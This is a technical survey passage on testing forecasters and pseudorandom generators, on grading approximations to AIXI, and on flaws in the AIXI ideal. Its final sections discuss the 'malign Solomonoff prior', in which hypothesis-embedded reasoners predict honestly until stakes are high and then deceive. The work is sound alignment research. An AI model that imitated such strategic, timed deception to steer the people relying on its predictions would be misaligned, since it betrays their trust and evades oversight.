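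Yao proved that a generator passes every efficient test if it passes the prediction test. Suppose some test outputs 1 on 60% of a generator's 1,000-bit strings and on 50% of random ones. One can also run the test on mixed strings, whose first i bits come from the generator and whose other bits come from coin flips. As i goes from 0 to 1,000, the share on which the test outputs 1 rises by ten percentage points, so at some position, replacing a coin flip with the generator's bit raises it by at least 0.01 points. The test therefore helps distinguish the generator's next bit from a coin flip, and one can turn it into a predictor that is right at least 50.01% of the time.

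A pseudorandom string can be far from random by other measures. Suppose a generator stretches a 256-bit seed to a million bits. It can produce at most $2^{256}$ of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ million-bit strings, so a truly random string is almost certainly not among them. A short program containing the seed can print the whole output, so the output's Kolmogorov complexity might be only a few thousand bits, compared with about a million for most strings of that length. A tester with unlimited time could distinguish the generator's output from random strings by trying every seed.

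The Solomonoff predictor would lose at most a few thousand bits on this output, so it would predict nearly all of it with near certainty. A predictor that always assigns probability one half to the next bit loses a million bits. Its predictions here are far from the ideal's, but if the generator is sound, no efficient predictor does noticeably better on average.

Unlike a logical inductor, the generator can run faster than its testers, because a tester who has its program still lacks the seed.

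Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Passing a list of familiar tests is much weaker evidence than a proof based on such a function. Blum and Micali's example is a classical generator that multiplies its last number by a constant, adds a second constant and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third. Its numbers look well mixed, but Plumstead showed how to infer the sequence without knowing the three constants.

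### Forecasts judged by outcomes

A tester of random strings can flip coins to get truly random ones for comparison, but a tester of survival forecasts sees only whether each patient lived, never the true probability. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares outcomes. A tester receives a person's record with either the actual outcome or one drawn at random using the predictor's probability. The predictor meets the standard, for a given class of testers and a tolerance ε, if each tester's chance of outputting 1 differs by at most ε between the two cases.

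Suppose it rains every Monday, Wednesday and Friday and stays dry every Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. A forecaster who works those six days always gives a 50% chance of rain. The forecaster passes a plain calibration test, because half of the days are wet. A tester who sees only the outcome can't distinguish real outcomes from those simulated from the forecast, because both are wet half the time. But a tester who also sees the day of the week can output 1 whenever the outcome fits the weekly pattern. Real outcomes always fit and simulated ones fit half the time, so the tester's rate of outputting 1 is 50 percentage points higher on real outcomes.

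Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires calibration within every group in a stated collection as well as overall. If the groups are the six weekdays, the forecaster fails on each of them. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) presents multicalibration as a protection against discrimination, and states that a multicalibrated predictor exists for any true probabilities and any collection of large groups. The predictor need only be slightly more complex than a description of the groups, however complicated the process that produces the outcomes.

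Dwork and colleagues show that much depends on what the testers may access. In the table, s is the size of a tester's circuit, q is the number of queries it may make, and d is the number of bits in a person's record.

| What testers see | Closely related condition | Predictor size that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| record and outcome | correct average forecast in every group | about $s/\varepsilon^2$ |
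| also the forecast for that person | multicalibration | about $s/\varepsilon^2$ |
| also forecasts for other people of their choice | none given | $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| the predictor's code, for testers of polynomial size | none given | $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

None of these sizes depends on how complicated the true probabilities are. To build the predictor, one starts with any forecasts, looks for a tester that can tell simulated outcomes from real ones, shifts the forecasts in the direction its success indicates, and repeats this until no such tester remains. A shift of the right size reduces the mean squared distance from the true probabilities by at least ε², even though those probabilities are unknown. If the initial forecasts are all 50%, that distance is at most a quarter, so with ε = 0.05 the process stops within 100 rounds.

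The process may stop while its predictions are still far from the true probabilities. Suppose a pseudorandom function of the date, with a secret seed, determines whether it rains. The true probability is then 0 or 1 every day, so a constant forecast of 50% is always off by a half. But no efficient tester can detect the error, because it can't distinguish the outcomes from fair coin flips. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce an incorrect model whose error no efficient inspection will reveal.

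Finite data can reveal a violation of this standard, but not of the logical induction criterion. With 10,000 independent records, an auditor can run a tester on the real outcomes and on simulated ones, and estimate the gap between the results to within about two percentage points. The number of records needed grows only logarithmically with the number of testers checked at once. A pass applies only to the testers used and the population the records came from.

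The extra computation required in the lower half of the table seems to be partly unavoidable. Testers that can query the predictor can use its answers to easy cases to check its answers to harder ones, then use those to check harder ones still. Dwork and colleagues prove, under a plausible assumption about how hard it is to count fully connected groups in a network, that some fast testers of this kind force the predictor to be far slower than they are. They argue from this that auditors should be able to query the risk-prediction programs used in courts, rather than just see past predictions.

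### Passing a test without knowing anything

The main objection to judging forecasters this way is that someone who knows nothing about the weather could pass. Suppose Alice, the tester, only checks that Bob's average forecast ends up close to the share of wet days. Bob forecasts 50% on the first day. After that, he forecasts 100% whenever his forecasts so far add up to less than the number of wet days, and 0% whenever they add up to more. Whatever the weather, the two totals differ by exactly half a day from the first day on, so after 1,000 days Bob's average forecast differs from the share of wet days by 0.05 percentage points.

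This trick fails ordinary calibration, because it may rain on only half of the days when Bob forecasts 100%. But Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated with high probability on every sequence. In 2003 Sandroni showed that a randomizing forecaster can also pass, with high probability on every sequence, any test that ends after a fixed number of periods and is likely to pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

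Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, drop the fixed deadline. Bob commits at the start to a theory, which gives a forecast for every possible history, and Alice can reject it at any finite date. They assume the following:

- Whatever process generates the outcomes, a forecaster who reports its true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
- Alice's decision to reject depends only on the outcomes so far and the theory's predictions up to that date. If she rejects one theory, she must also reject any other that agrees with it up to then.
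- Bob knows the test or, if Alice picks it at random, the probabilities she uses.

Bob may also choose his theory at random, and he has unlimited computing power. For any δ > 0, he then has a method of choosing a theory that will pass with probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every sequence of outcomes.

The proof treats the test as a game between Bob and Nature, which Bob wins if he passes. If he knew the probabilities with which Nature picks outcomes, he could announce them and pass with probability at least 1 − ε, which the test guarantees to anyone who announces the true probabilities. A minimax theorem then shows that a single randomized strategy lets him do almost as well without knowing them, whatever Nature does.

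More elaborate calibration tests have the same problem, because the theorem also covers tests that check calibration separately on odd and even days, or on any countable list of such subsequences. Letting Alice wait for ever before deciding does not help either. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, proves that a forecaster who predicts one period at a time can pass any test of the infinite record that passes the true probabilities, if the test is a Borel function. Borel functions are a very broad class, and the only exception he constructs for such forecasts relies on the axiom of choice.

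### Which assumptions can go

Alice can do better if she can use predictions about events that have not happened yet. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test that the true process passes with probability one, but that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. However, Bob must hand over his entire theory in advance, which few real forecasters could do. Fortnow and Vohra also object, in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2006), that tests of this kind are computationally infeasible.

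Alice can also restrict the theories she is willing to consider. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) gives a test of period-by-period forecasts that works when the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. Not every restriction helps. Olszewski and Sandroni's result still holds if all forecasts must lie between, say, 40% and 60%, but not if they must all lie outside that range, because Bob can then no longer hedge with forecasts near 50%. Under any of these restrictions, Alice may reject a forecaster who reports the true probabilities if she has excluded the true process.

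Fortnow and Vohra limit Bob's computing power instead. For any limit on a forecaster's running time, they construct a test that passes a forecaster who gives the true probabilities and takes only polynomially longer to run than the limit. On one particular sequence, built by a diagonal construction like Putnam's, the test fails every forecaster within the limit once the sequence is long enough.

Their factoring test shows that a test can be much easier to run than to pass without knowing the source. Suppose the outcomes, read as binary code, spell out the number 8,051 followed by its prime factors, 97 and 83. Alice fails Bob if, after seeing 8,051, he gave the correct factors a probability below 1%. She can check the factors by multiplying them and testing that they are prime. If Bob reports the true probabilities, he rarely fails, because factors with a true probability below 1% appear less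 than 1% of the time. But to pass on every sequence without knowing the source, he must give at least 1% to the correct factors of every number. Anyone could then factor a number by drawing a few hundred samples from his forecasts, and nobody knows an efficient way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer. The source can produce these sequences without factoring, by picking the primes first and multiplying them.

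A stronger version requires the ignorant forecaster to act as the prover in an interactive proof, where a weak checker questions a powerful prover. Fortnow and Vohra conclude that Sandroni's theorem has "little relevance to the testing of practical forecasting algorithms".

That conclusion seems too broad. Rainfall data don't contain factorizations, and everyone passes the factoring test on data without them. Bob's trick for the average takes one addition a day, and researchers have found polynomial-time strategies for passing each of the calibration tests. Limits on computation therefore rescue some specially designed tests, but not the ones people commonly use.

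Later work changed the question in other ways. *Can theories be tested?*, by Chung, Lui and Pass, borrows from cryptography several definitions of what it means for a test to pass informed forecasters and fail uninformed ones. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract that pays according to the outcomes. Earlier results had shown that no contract can attract every informed expert and deter the uninformed if an expert either knows the right model or doesn't. The paper finds that a contract can do both if the expert can acquire more information, because this raises the expected payment for the informed experts who would otherwise be hardest to attract.

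### Ignorance and usefulness

These theorems concern whether a test can reveal that a forecaster knows the true probabilities. A user may care only whether the forecasts are good, and an ignorant forecaster can make good ones. Suppose the weather repeats every week, Alice checks Bob's average on each weekday separately, and Bob runs his trick separately for each weekday. In the first week he forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day. Monday is wet, so he forecasts 100% for later Mondays, and Tuesday is dry, so he forecasts 0% for later Tuesdays. From the second week onwards, all his forecasts are exactly right. Bob started out knowing nothing about the weather, but he could satisfy these testers on this sequence only by learning the pattern.

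If fair coin flips decide the weather, the same strategy passes Alice's test, but its forecasts after the first week are all 0% or 100%, and half of them are wrong. Testers who can see the forecasts would catch this, since it rains on only about half of the days forecast at 100%. The value of a pass therefore depends on which bad forecasts the testers can detect, and not on whether the forecaster was trying to satisfy them. The market maker in logical induction also sets its prices by working out what the traders would do, but those prices are useful because the class of traders is so large.

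Anticipating the testers matters more when the class is small. A pseudorandom generator has to withstand every efficient tester, including those that people devise after seeing its program, whereas Olszewski and Sandroni's Bob needs to withstand only the test he has been told about. They prove that he cannot prepare for all of them at once. However he randomizes, some test that meets their second condition and passes a truthful forecaster at least half the time will reject him on some sequence of outcomes, with probability as close to 1 as one likes. Alice therefore gains by keeping her choice of test secret, though Bob may learn something about it from each verdict she announces.

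## Grading approximations to AIXI

Approximations to AIXI are harder to grade than approximations to a Solomonoff predictor because an agent's actions affect both what happens next and what the agent gets to see, whereas a forecast of rain has no effect on the weather.

### AIXI's formula

At step t, when it looks ahead to step t+m, AIXI takes the action

$$a_t^*=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\bigl[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

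The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each q is a program that could be the environment. When the reference machine U runs q on the agent's actions a, it outputs an observation o and a reward r at each step. The last sum covers the programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far and then continue with one particular future. As in the Solomonoff prior, a program of ℓ(q) bits adds $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so the sum is the weight of that future. The square brackets contain the total reward from now on in that future.

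The expectimax operation alternates sums, which average over what the environment might do, with maxima, which select the best action at each later step. The arg max at the front selects the action with the highest result.

### What closeness could mean

Regret compares the losses of two predictors on the same data. We can't compare two agents this way from one agent's record, because the second agent would have acted differently and received different data. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what rewards other actions would have brought.

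The difference matters even if the agent's only task is to guess the next bit of a sequence for a reward. If the shortest program for the sequence has K bits, a Solomonoff predictor makes at most a constant multiple of K errors. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's exposition of the theory, gives only a bound proportional to $2^K$ for AIXI with a look-ahead of one step, because an error may rule out a single misleading program instead of half the remaining weight. For K = 20, this raises the bound from tens of errors to about a million. Hutter suspects that the true bound is much closer to K.

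An agent's mistakes can also be permanent. Suppose an agent must go through one of three doors at the first step, the door locks behind it, and nothing it does later affects its reward. The ideal gives weight 0.9 to environment A and 0.1 to environment B.

| First action | Reward per step in A | Reward per step in B | Expected reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.6 | 0 | 0.54 |
| right | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
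| straight ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ideal goes left on the first of 1,000 steps. Suppose one approximation goes right and another goes straight ahead, and both then copy the ideal's remaining actions. Each matches 99.9% of the ideal's actions, but under the ideal's prior, going right lowers expected reward by only 0.01 per step, while going straight ahead loses all of it. If B is the true environment, the approximation that went right earns 0.8 per step and the ideal earns nothing.

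Agreement in actions is a poor measure of closeness to AIXI, and expected value under AIXI's prior is a better one. But users want an agent that succeeds in the true environment, and closeness to AIXI helps with that only if the prior is reasonable.

### Priors that stop AIXI from exploring

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic" universal prior for any computable policy, even a bad one. Under this prior, AIXI follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so.

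The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture and a small threshold, say 0.01. It adds an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. This environment gets a hundred times the weight of the original mixture. The result still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is also a universal mixture.

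While the agent follows the policy, the punishing environment and the original mixture make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. Deviating would earn nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the original mixture, so its expected value is at most 0.01/1.01, just under 0.01. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as the policy's expected value is more than 0.01.

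A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI forever on a lever that gives a reward of 0.02 when another lever gives 1. In a game that rewards each correctly predicted bit, such a prior could hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. A Solomonoff predictor with a bad reference machine makes only a bounded number of extra errors, because it receives the data that correct it whatever it predicts. AIXI with a dogmatic prior never takes the action that would produce such data.

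*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts that a bad prior can prevent AIXI from ever acting optimally. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), however, states that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment to which it gives positive prior probability, which the lever example contradicts.

Requiring that the chosen machine and some standard one can each simulate the other with a short translation program would answer the objection that these priors come from unnatural machines, but it would exclude only complicated dogmas. If the threshold is 1/1,000, the dogmatic machine needs only 10 extra bits to run the standard one. In the other direction, the translation must describe the policy and the threshold, which takes few bits if the policy is "do nothing". The requirement also leaves open which machine is the standard one.

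### Pareto optimality and the Legg–Hutter measure

For any universal prior, AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, so this property doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies. Suppose policy S beats policy P in this sense. The two must then choose different actions after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes P's action and 0 forever otherwise. S does worse than P in that environment, which contradicts the assumption that S does at least as well everywhere.

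The Legg–Hutter measure is the intelligence score that AIXI maximizes by definition. For a policy π it is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi}$$

Here $V_\nu^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted reward of π in environment ν, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of ν. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposed the measure with the aim of giving a definition that was formal, objective and usable as a practical test.

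Leike and Hutter's results undermine the claim to objectivity. For any version of AIXI, one can define an environment that gives reward 0 forever after that AIXI's first action and reward 1 forever after any other first action. Under a new universal mixture that gives this environment weight 0.999, that AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Even with the original measure, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior for a terrible policy scores close to the minimum. And for any computable policy, including doing nothing, and any chosen margin, some universal prior puts the policy's score within that margin of the maximum.

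*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also criticizes the measure. It supports judging performance across many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that building a practical test is not straightforward, because a program can compute the measure only in the limit.

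A computable agent can in principle score as close to AIXI as one likes. If each step's reward counts for 1% less than the previous one's, the rewards after the first 1,000 steps carry less than 0.005% of the total weight. An agent with a table of AIXI's actions for those 1,000 steps would therefore score within 0.00005 of AIXI. Such a table exists, but nobody has a general method for filling it in.

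### Asymptotic optimality and its price

To avoid dependence on a prior, we can require an agent to eventually do well in every computable environment. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable from its current position goes to zero. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can achieve this in every computable environment. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap's average over time goes to zero. Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI fails to meet even this weaker standard because it may stop exploring too early. Lattimore's agent BayesExp meets it by adding periods of exploration.

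Another repair is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the agent's expected value converges to the optimum. If the environment always allows recovery from mistakes, and the discounting meets some minor conditions, the gap between the agent's average reward per step and the best policy's goes to zero.

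Asymptotic optimality can be worthless when an agent can't recover from its mistakes. Suppose a door leads to a room with no exit where every action gives zero reward. An agent that walks in is optimal from then on, because no other action there would earn more. The standard can also require such risks. If an agent never opens a door that it considers almost certainly fatal, it fails the standard in the computable environment where the best rewards are behind that door. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp must take exploratory actions that it rates as very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They leave open what a good standard for general agents would be.

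### AIXItl

AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, limits program length to l bits, computing time to t per step, and the length of proofs. It first checks every possible proof up to the length limit and keeps the programs proven never to overestimate their expected reward under AIXI's mixture. At each step it runs each of these programs for up to t units of time. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of expected reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

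*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* proves that the value AIXItl claims is always at least as high as the value claimed by any program within the limits whose claims have been proven to be lower bounds on its true value. This grades the agent by value under AIXI's prior, and the proofs guarantee that the grade is not an overestimate. The theorem does not cover programs that may act very well but lack a short proof of a high claim. AIXItl also takes an enormous amount of computation. With l = 100, there could be about $10^{30}$ programs to run at every step, and the initial search through proofs takes far longer still.

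Leike found a further weakness, which he calls the Gödel prior. Suppose the proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. One can build a reference machine that spends part of each step searching for a contradiction in these axioms and, if it finds one, makes every program output an expected reward of 2, above the maximum of 1. If the axioms are consistent, the machine behaves like an ordinary one. But any proof that a program never overstates its reward would also prove that the axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's theorem, no such proof can be made from the axioms themselves if they are consistent. AIXItl would therefore keep no programs.

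Leike calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated". A nearly optimal version of AIXI is limit computable, so one can run the program that approximates it and stop after a fixed time. As the time limit grows, the behaviour of this time-limited program converges to nearly optimal behaviour, whereas AIXItl is not guaranteed to converge.

### The Monte Carlo approximation and its successors

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built the first version of AIXI that could run on real tasks. It replaces the mixture over all programs with context tree weighting, adapted to take actions into account, and the full expectimax calculation with a tree search that samples possible futures and concentrates on promising ones. In their cheese maze, with 4 actions, 16 observations and 3 possible rewards, eight steps could unfold in about $2\times10^{18}$ ways, but the agent needed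 only 500 samples per action to play near-optimally.

The table gives its scores on eight small tasks, averaged over 5,000 steps after training. The simple planner uses the same learned model but rates each immediate action by following it with random actions.

| Task | Training steps | Search time per action | Average reward, tree search | Average reward, simple planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
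| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Some of these scores can be compared with the best possible score. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until it loses to rock, then play paper for a certain win. Against random play, scissors breaks even on average and loses to rock a third of the time, so a quarter of all rounds are certain wins. The best average reward is therefore 0.25, which the agent achieved. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the best possible average against a perfect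 opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056.

In extended tiger, the agent has to find out which of two doors hides a tiger. It can listen for the tiger only while seated, losing 1 point each time, and must stand up before opening a door. The simple planner scored −0.97, about what an agent would get by listening forever. Presumably it stays seated because standing up looks bad if random actions follow.

Veness and colleagues also compared the agent with two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ. The agent matched or beat both on every task, but the comparison is incomplete because U-Tree was too slow for long training runs and Active-LZ couldn't handle tic-tac-toe. On a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ states, the agent kept improving with more training and more search. It learned to find food and flee from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

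These tests measured the agent's success in the true environment, not how closely it followed AIXI. The agent did not explore the way AIXI does. Its look-ahead of 2 to 12 steps was too short to show the benefit of most exploration, so during training it took random actions, with a probability that started at 90% or more and gradually declined. The scores are evidence that its model and planner work on small tasks, but they provide little evidence about how AIXI decides when to explore.

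Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle images or sound. Within a few years, researchers made much more progress without trying to approximate AIXI. Leike's thesis describes the deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues (2015), which learned Atari games from screen pixels and reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 games.

Work on AIXI has since moved away from exhaustive planning. The agent Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions and uses these predictions to better estimate each action's value. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) instead applies induction directly to returns, the rewards collected over a fixed number of steps. It rounds each return down to one of M levels between 0 and 1, which changes the return by less than 1/M.

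### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, don't approximate AIXI. They carry the approach of logical induction over from beliefs to decisions. In each round, an agent chooses from a finite set of options, announces an estimate of its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Its challengers are hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. They might be, for example, all functions computable within some time limit. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

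1. In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent tests it by taking the options it recommends. In the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, the rewards from the tests so far must fall short of what it promised by a total that grows without limit.

The two conditions constrain an agent's choices only in combination, because an agent that always estimates 0 meets the first and one that always estimates 1 meets the second, whatever they choose. Suppose each round offers either a sure payment of x or a bet that pays the value of a remote binary digit of π. The hypothesis "take the sure payment and expect x" is always accurate, so the agent's estimate can be below x only finitely often. If the agent can't predict the digits, following the hypothesis "take the bet and expect 0.49"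 earns more on average than expected, so the estimate must eventually stay at 0.49 or above. The same holds for every other number below one half. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, it must earn the larger of x and one half on average. It therefore learns to bet when x is below one half and to take the payment when x is above it.

The construction is an auction in which every hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is smaller. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the bidder receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for the bet on π loses 0.4 on average each time it wins the auction, so it soon runs out of wealth. Each hypothesis gets a small allowance every round, so even a discredited one can bid again from time to time. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses.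 It can't manage with less, by a diagonal argument like Putnam's, because a hypothesis could then always promise 1 for an option the agent doesn't take, and so never be tested.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an efficient method can always identify an option whose reward is at least some known amount, the agent will receive at least that much on average. The same holds for options whose rewards are random, or merely unpredictable with the available computing power.

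Their criterion differs from low regret, which requires comparing the agent's reward with what other options would have paid. Suppose an agent chooses option 1 with probability p, and the environment can predict p. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more. An agent that always chooses option 1 earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because option 2 would have paid 1. An agent that always chooses option 2 has no regret but earns only 0.25. The new criterion avoids favoring the agent that earns less because it uses only rewards that the agent actually receives.

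Like the logical induction criterion, this criterion concerns only the limit, so no finite record can violate it. But the auction also satisfies a bound that an auditor could check, because the agent's total estimates can exceed its total rewards by no more than the total allowances given out. If hypothesis i gets $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round n, the allowances total about 12.3 over the first 1,000 rounds, or 0.012 per round.

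The criterion is also permissive when agents interact. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, two such agents can learn to cooperate almost always. But they can also settle close to any other pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself.

The criterion judges each choice only by its immediate reward, which leaves out most of what makes AIXI's problem hard. Suppose the first round offers a choice between rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and taking the 0.6 reduces every later reward to zero. An agent that takes the 0.6 and then estimates zero forever can meet both conditions, since any hypothesis that keeps predicting more will fail its tests.

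## When the ideal itself is flawed

Measuring how closely a system approximates an ideal is useful only if moving closer to the ideal makes the system better. AIXI has the top score on the Legg–Hutter measure by definition, which makes this easy to assume in its case. If uncomputability were AIXI's only drawback, every closer approximation would be an improvement.

One can test the assumption by asking what would happen if someone could run the ideal. If the result would be useless or dangerous to the people who wanted it, then close enough approximations will be too, and they shouldn't be rewarded for matching the ideal. AIXI with a dogmatic prior fails this test, but a defender can blame the choice of reference machine. Some critics argue more broadly that AIXI models its own situation incorrectly, that reasoners inside its hypotheses could manipulate the Solomonoff prior, and that reward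 is the wrong thing to maximize.

### An agent outside its world

In AIXI's formula, the agent's actions come from outside the program that represents the environment. For this reason Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. A real machine, however, runs on hardware that is part of the world it acts on. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant set out the problem of describing such agents, which they call embedded agency.

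Rob Bensinger argues that the mistake would have practical consequences. Suppose AIXI controls a robot and considers dropping an anvil on the computer it runs on. To predict its own destruction, it would have to favour programs that stop sending observations when the anvil lands. But its observations have never stopped before, and a program that fits the past data and then stops needs extra code to stop. If that code takes 20 bits, the program gets about a millionth of the weight of one that continues.

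An anonymous AIXI specialist disagreed with most of this, arguing that the end of all observations is in practice equivalent to an endless run of black images with a fixed reward, which a program can easily produce. Any learner, including a human, may do something fatal before finding out that it is fatal. AIXI can also learn about hardware damage in many cases. If a fault at step 718 makes the robot raise its right arm whenever AIXI selects the left, that is a computable fact about what actions do, like any other.

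These replies seem to answer much of the objection. AIXI could also learn from smaller accidents, since covering its camera darkens the picture and a dented arm stops responding. But the replies don't address the formula's assumption that AIXI will choose the best action at every later step. Because of this assumption, the formula can't account for events that would improve or impair AIXI's ability to choose.

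A machine able to run AIXI would need no upgrade, but a computable approximation would. Suppose a planner that samples 500 possible futures per action could give up one unit of reward for a processor that lets it sample 5,000. If it plans as AIXI does, it assumes that its later choices will be the best ones even without the upgrade, which is true of AIXI but not of its approximations. It therefore turns the processor down.

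AIXI itself has a problem when its environment contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that AIXI considers only lower semicomputable environments but is not lower semicomputable itself. Its mixture may therefore give the true environment no weight, and the usual convergence theorems do not apply.

### A prior that its own hypotheses could steer

Paul Christiano has argued that the Solomonoff prior is malign, meaning that some of the programs behind its predictions contain reasoners who would use those predictions for their own ends. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives a version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

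1. Some very short programs simulate universes with simple laws in which intelligent life develops.
2. Life with goals tends to spread, so it controls more and more of its universe.
3. To produce a string, a program must also specify an output channel. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, the channel might be one cell read at regular intervals. The inhabitants can learn to control such channels.
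4. They have a reason to do so if someone in another universe bases important decisions on the Solomonoff prior.
5. They therefore reproduce that person's data correctly until a prediction matters enough, and then output whatever serves them.
6. Together, these programs outweigh the honest program, which simulates the person's own universe and reads off the right sensor.

The last step is the hardest to assess, because nobody knows how to estimate the numbers it depends on. Suppose the laws of our universe take 300 bits to write down and picking out one camera takes another 200, so the honest program needs 500 bits. A simpler universe might need 250 bits for its laws and 20 for a channel that its inhabitants control. They can't imitate every stream of data, so they concentrate on the important ones. If our stream gets one part in $2^{100}$ of their effort, the total is 370 bits, and the manipulators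 outweigh the honest program by $2^{130}$ to 1. If it gets one part in $2^{300}$, the total is 570 bits, and the honest program outweighs them by $2^{70}$ to 1.

The regret bound limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. If an honest program is 500 bits long, the predictor's total loss exceeds that program's by at most about 500 bits, whatever the manipulators do. Any program that outputs a false bit drops out of the mixture. But at odds of $2^{130}$ to 1, one confident false prediction adds about 130 bits of loss, which is within the bound. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use in which one such error could be enough to do harm. People ask the predictor what a person in a sealed room will write after a year of thinking, and let the answer influence what they do.

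In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously than before because of embeddedness. Anything that makes inferences about our universe is also part of it, but Solomonoff induction has no bias towards hypotheses in which some agent is computing its predictions. Wyeth thinks this mistake lends the argument some credence, but still has many reservations. One is that inhabitants of different universes may want different predictions, so their influences could cancel out, although they could still push in a common direction if their values overlap.

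Comments on Wyeth's post suggest that a better decision theory might solve the problem, because manipulators gain nothing if a person would never act on manipulated predictions. The reply is that the person must first recognize the manipulation, which requires beliefs about the world that come from the same prior. This seems right, since a malign hypothesis would look like any other belief.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises another objection in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* The argument depends on a gap between the power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it, and it isn't obvious that this gap exists. A respondent answers that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem can differ enormously in efficiency.

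The commenters' main disagreement about computable approximations is over capping the length and running time of programs. One proposes mixing only programs within such caps, and observes that the mixture keeps the usual error bound against each of them. Another replies that a program with goals can stay far below any such bound by predicting honestly almost all the time and choosing when to lie. The reply is correct about the mathematics, because the bound limits the total error but not when errors occur.

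A time limit also changes which programs the predictor can use. Simulating our universe takes a vast amount of computation, so the limit excludes the program that predicts the data this way, along with many programs that simulate civilizations. The predictor then has to rely on fast shortcuts that fit the data, and one of these could be a general learning algorithm with its own prior.

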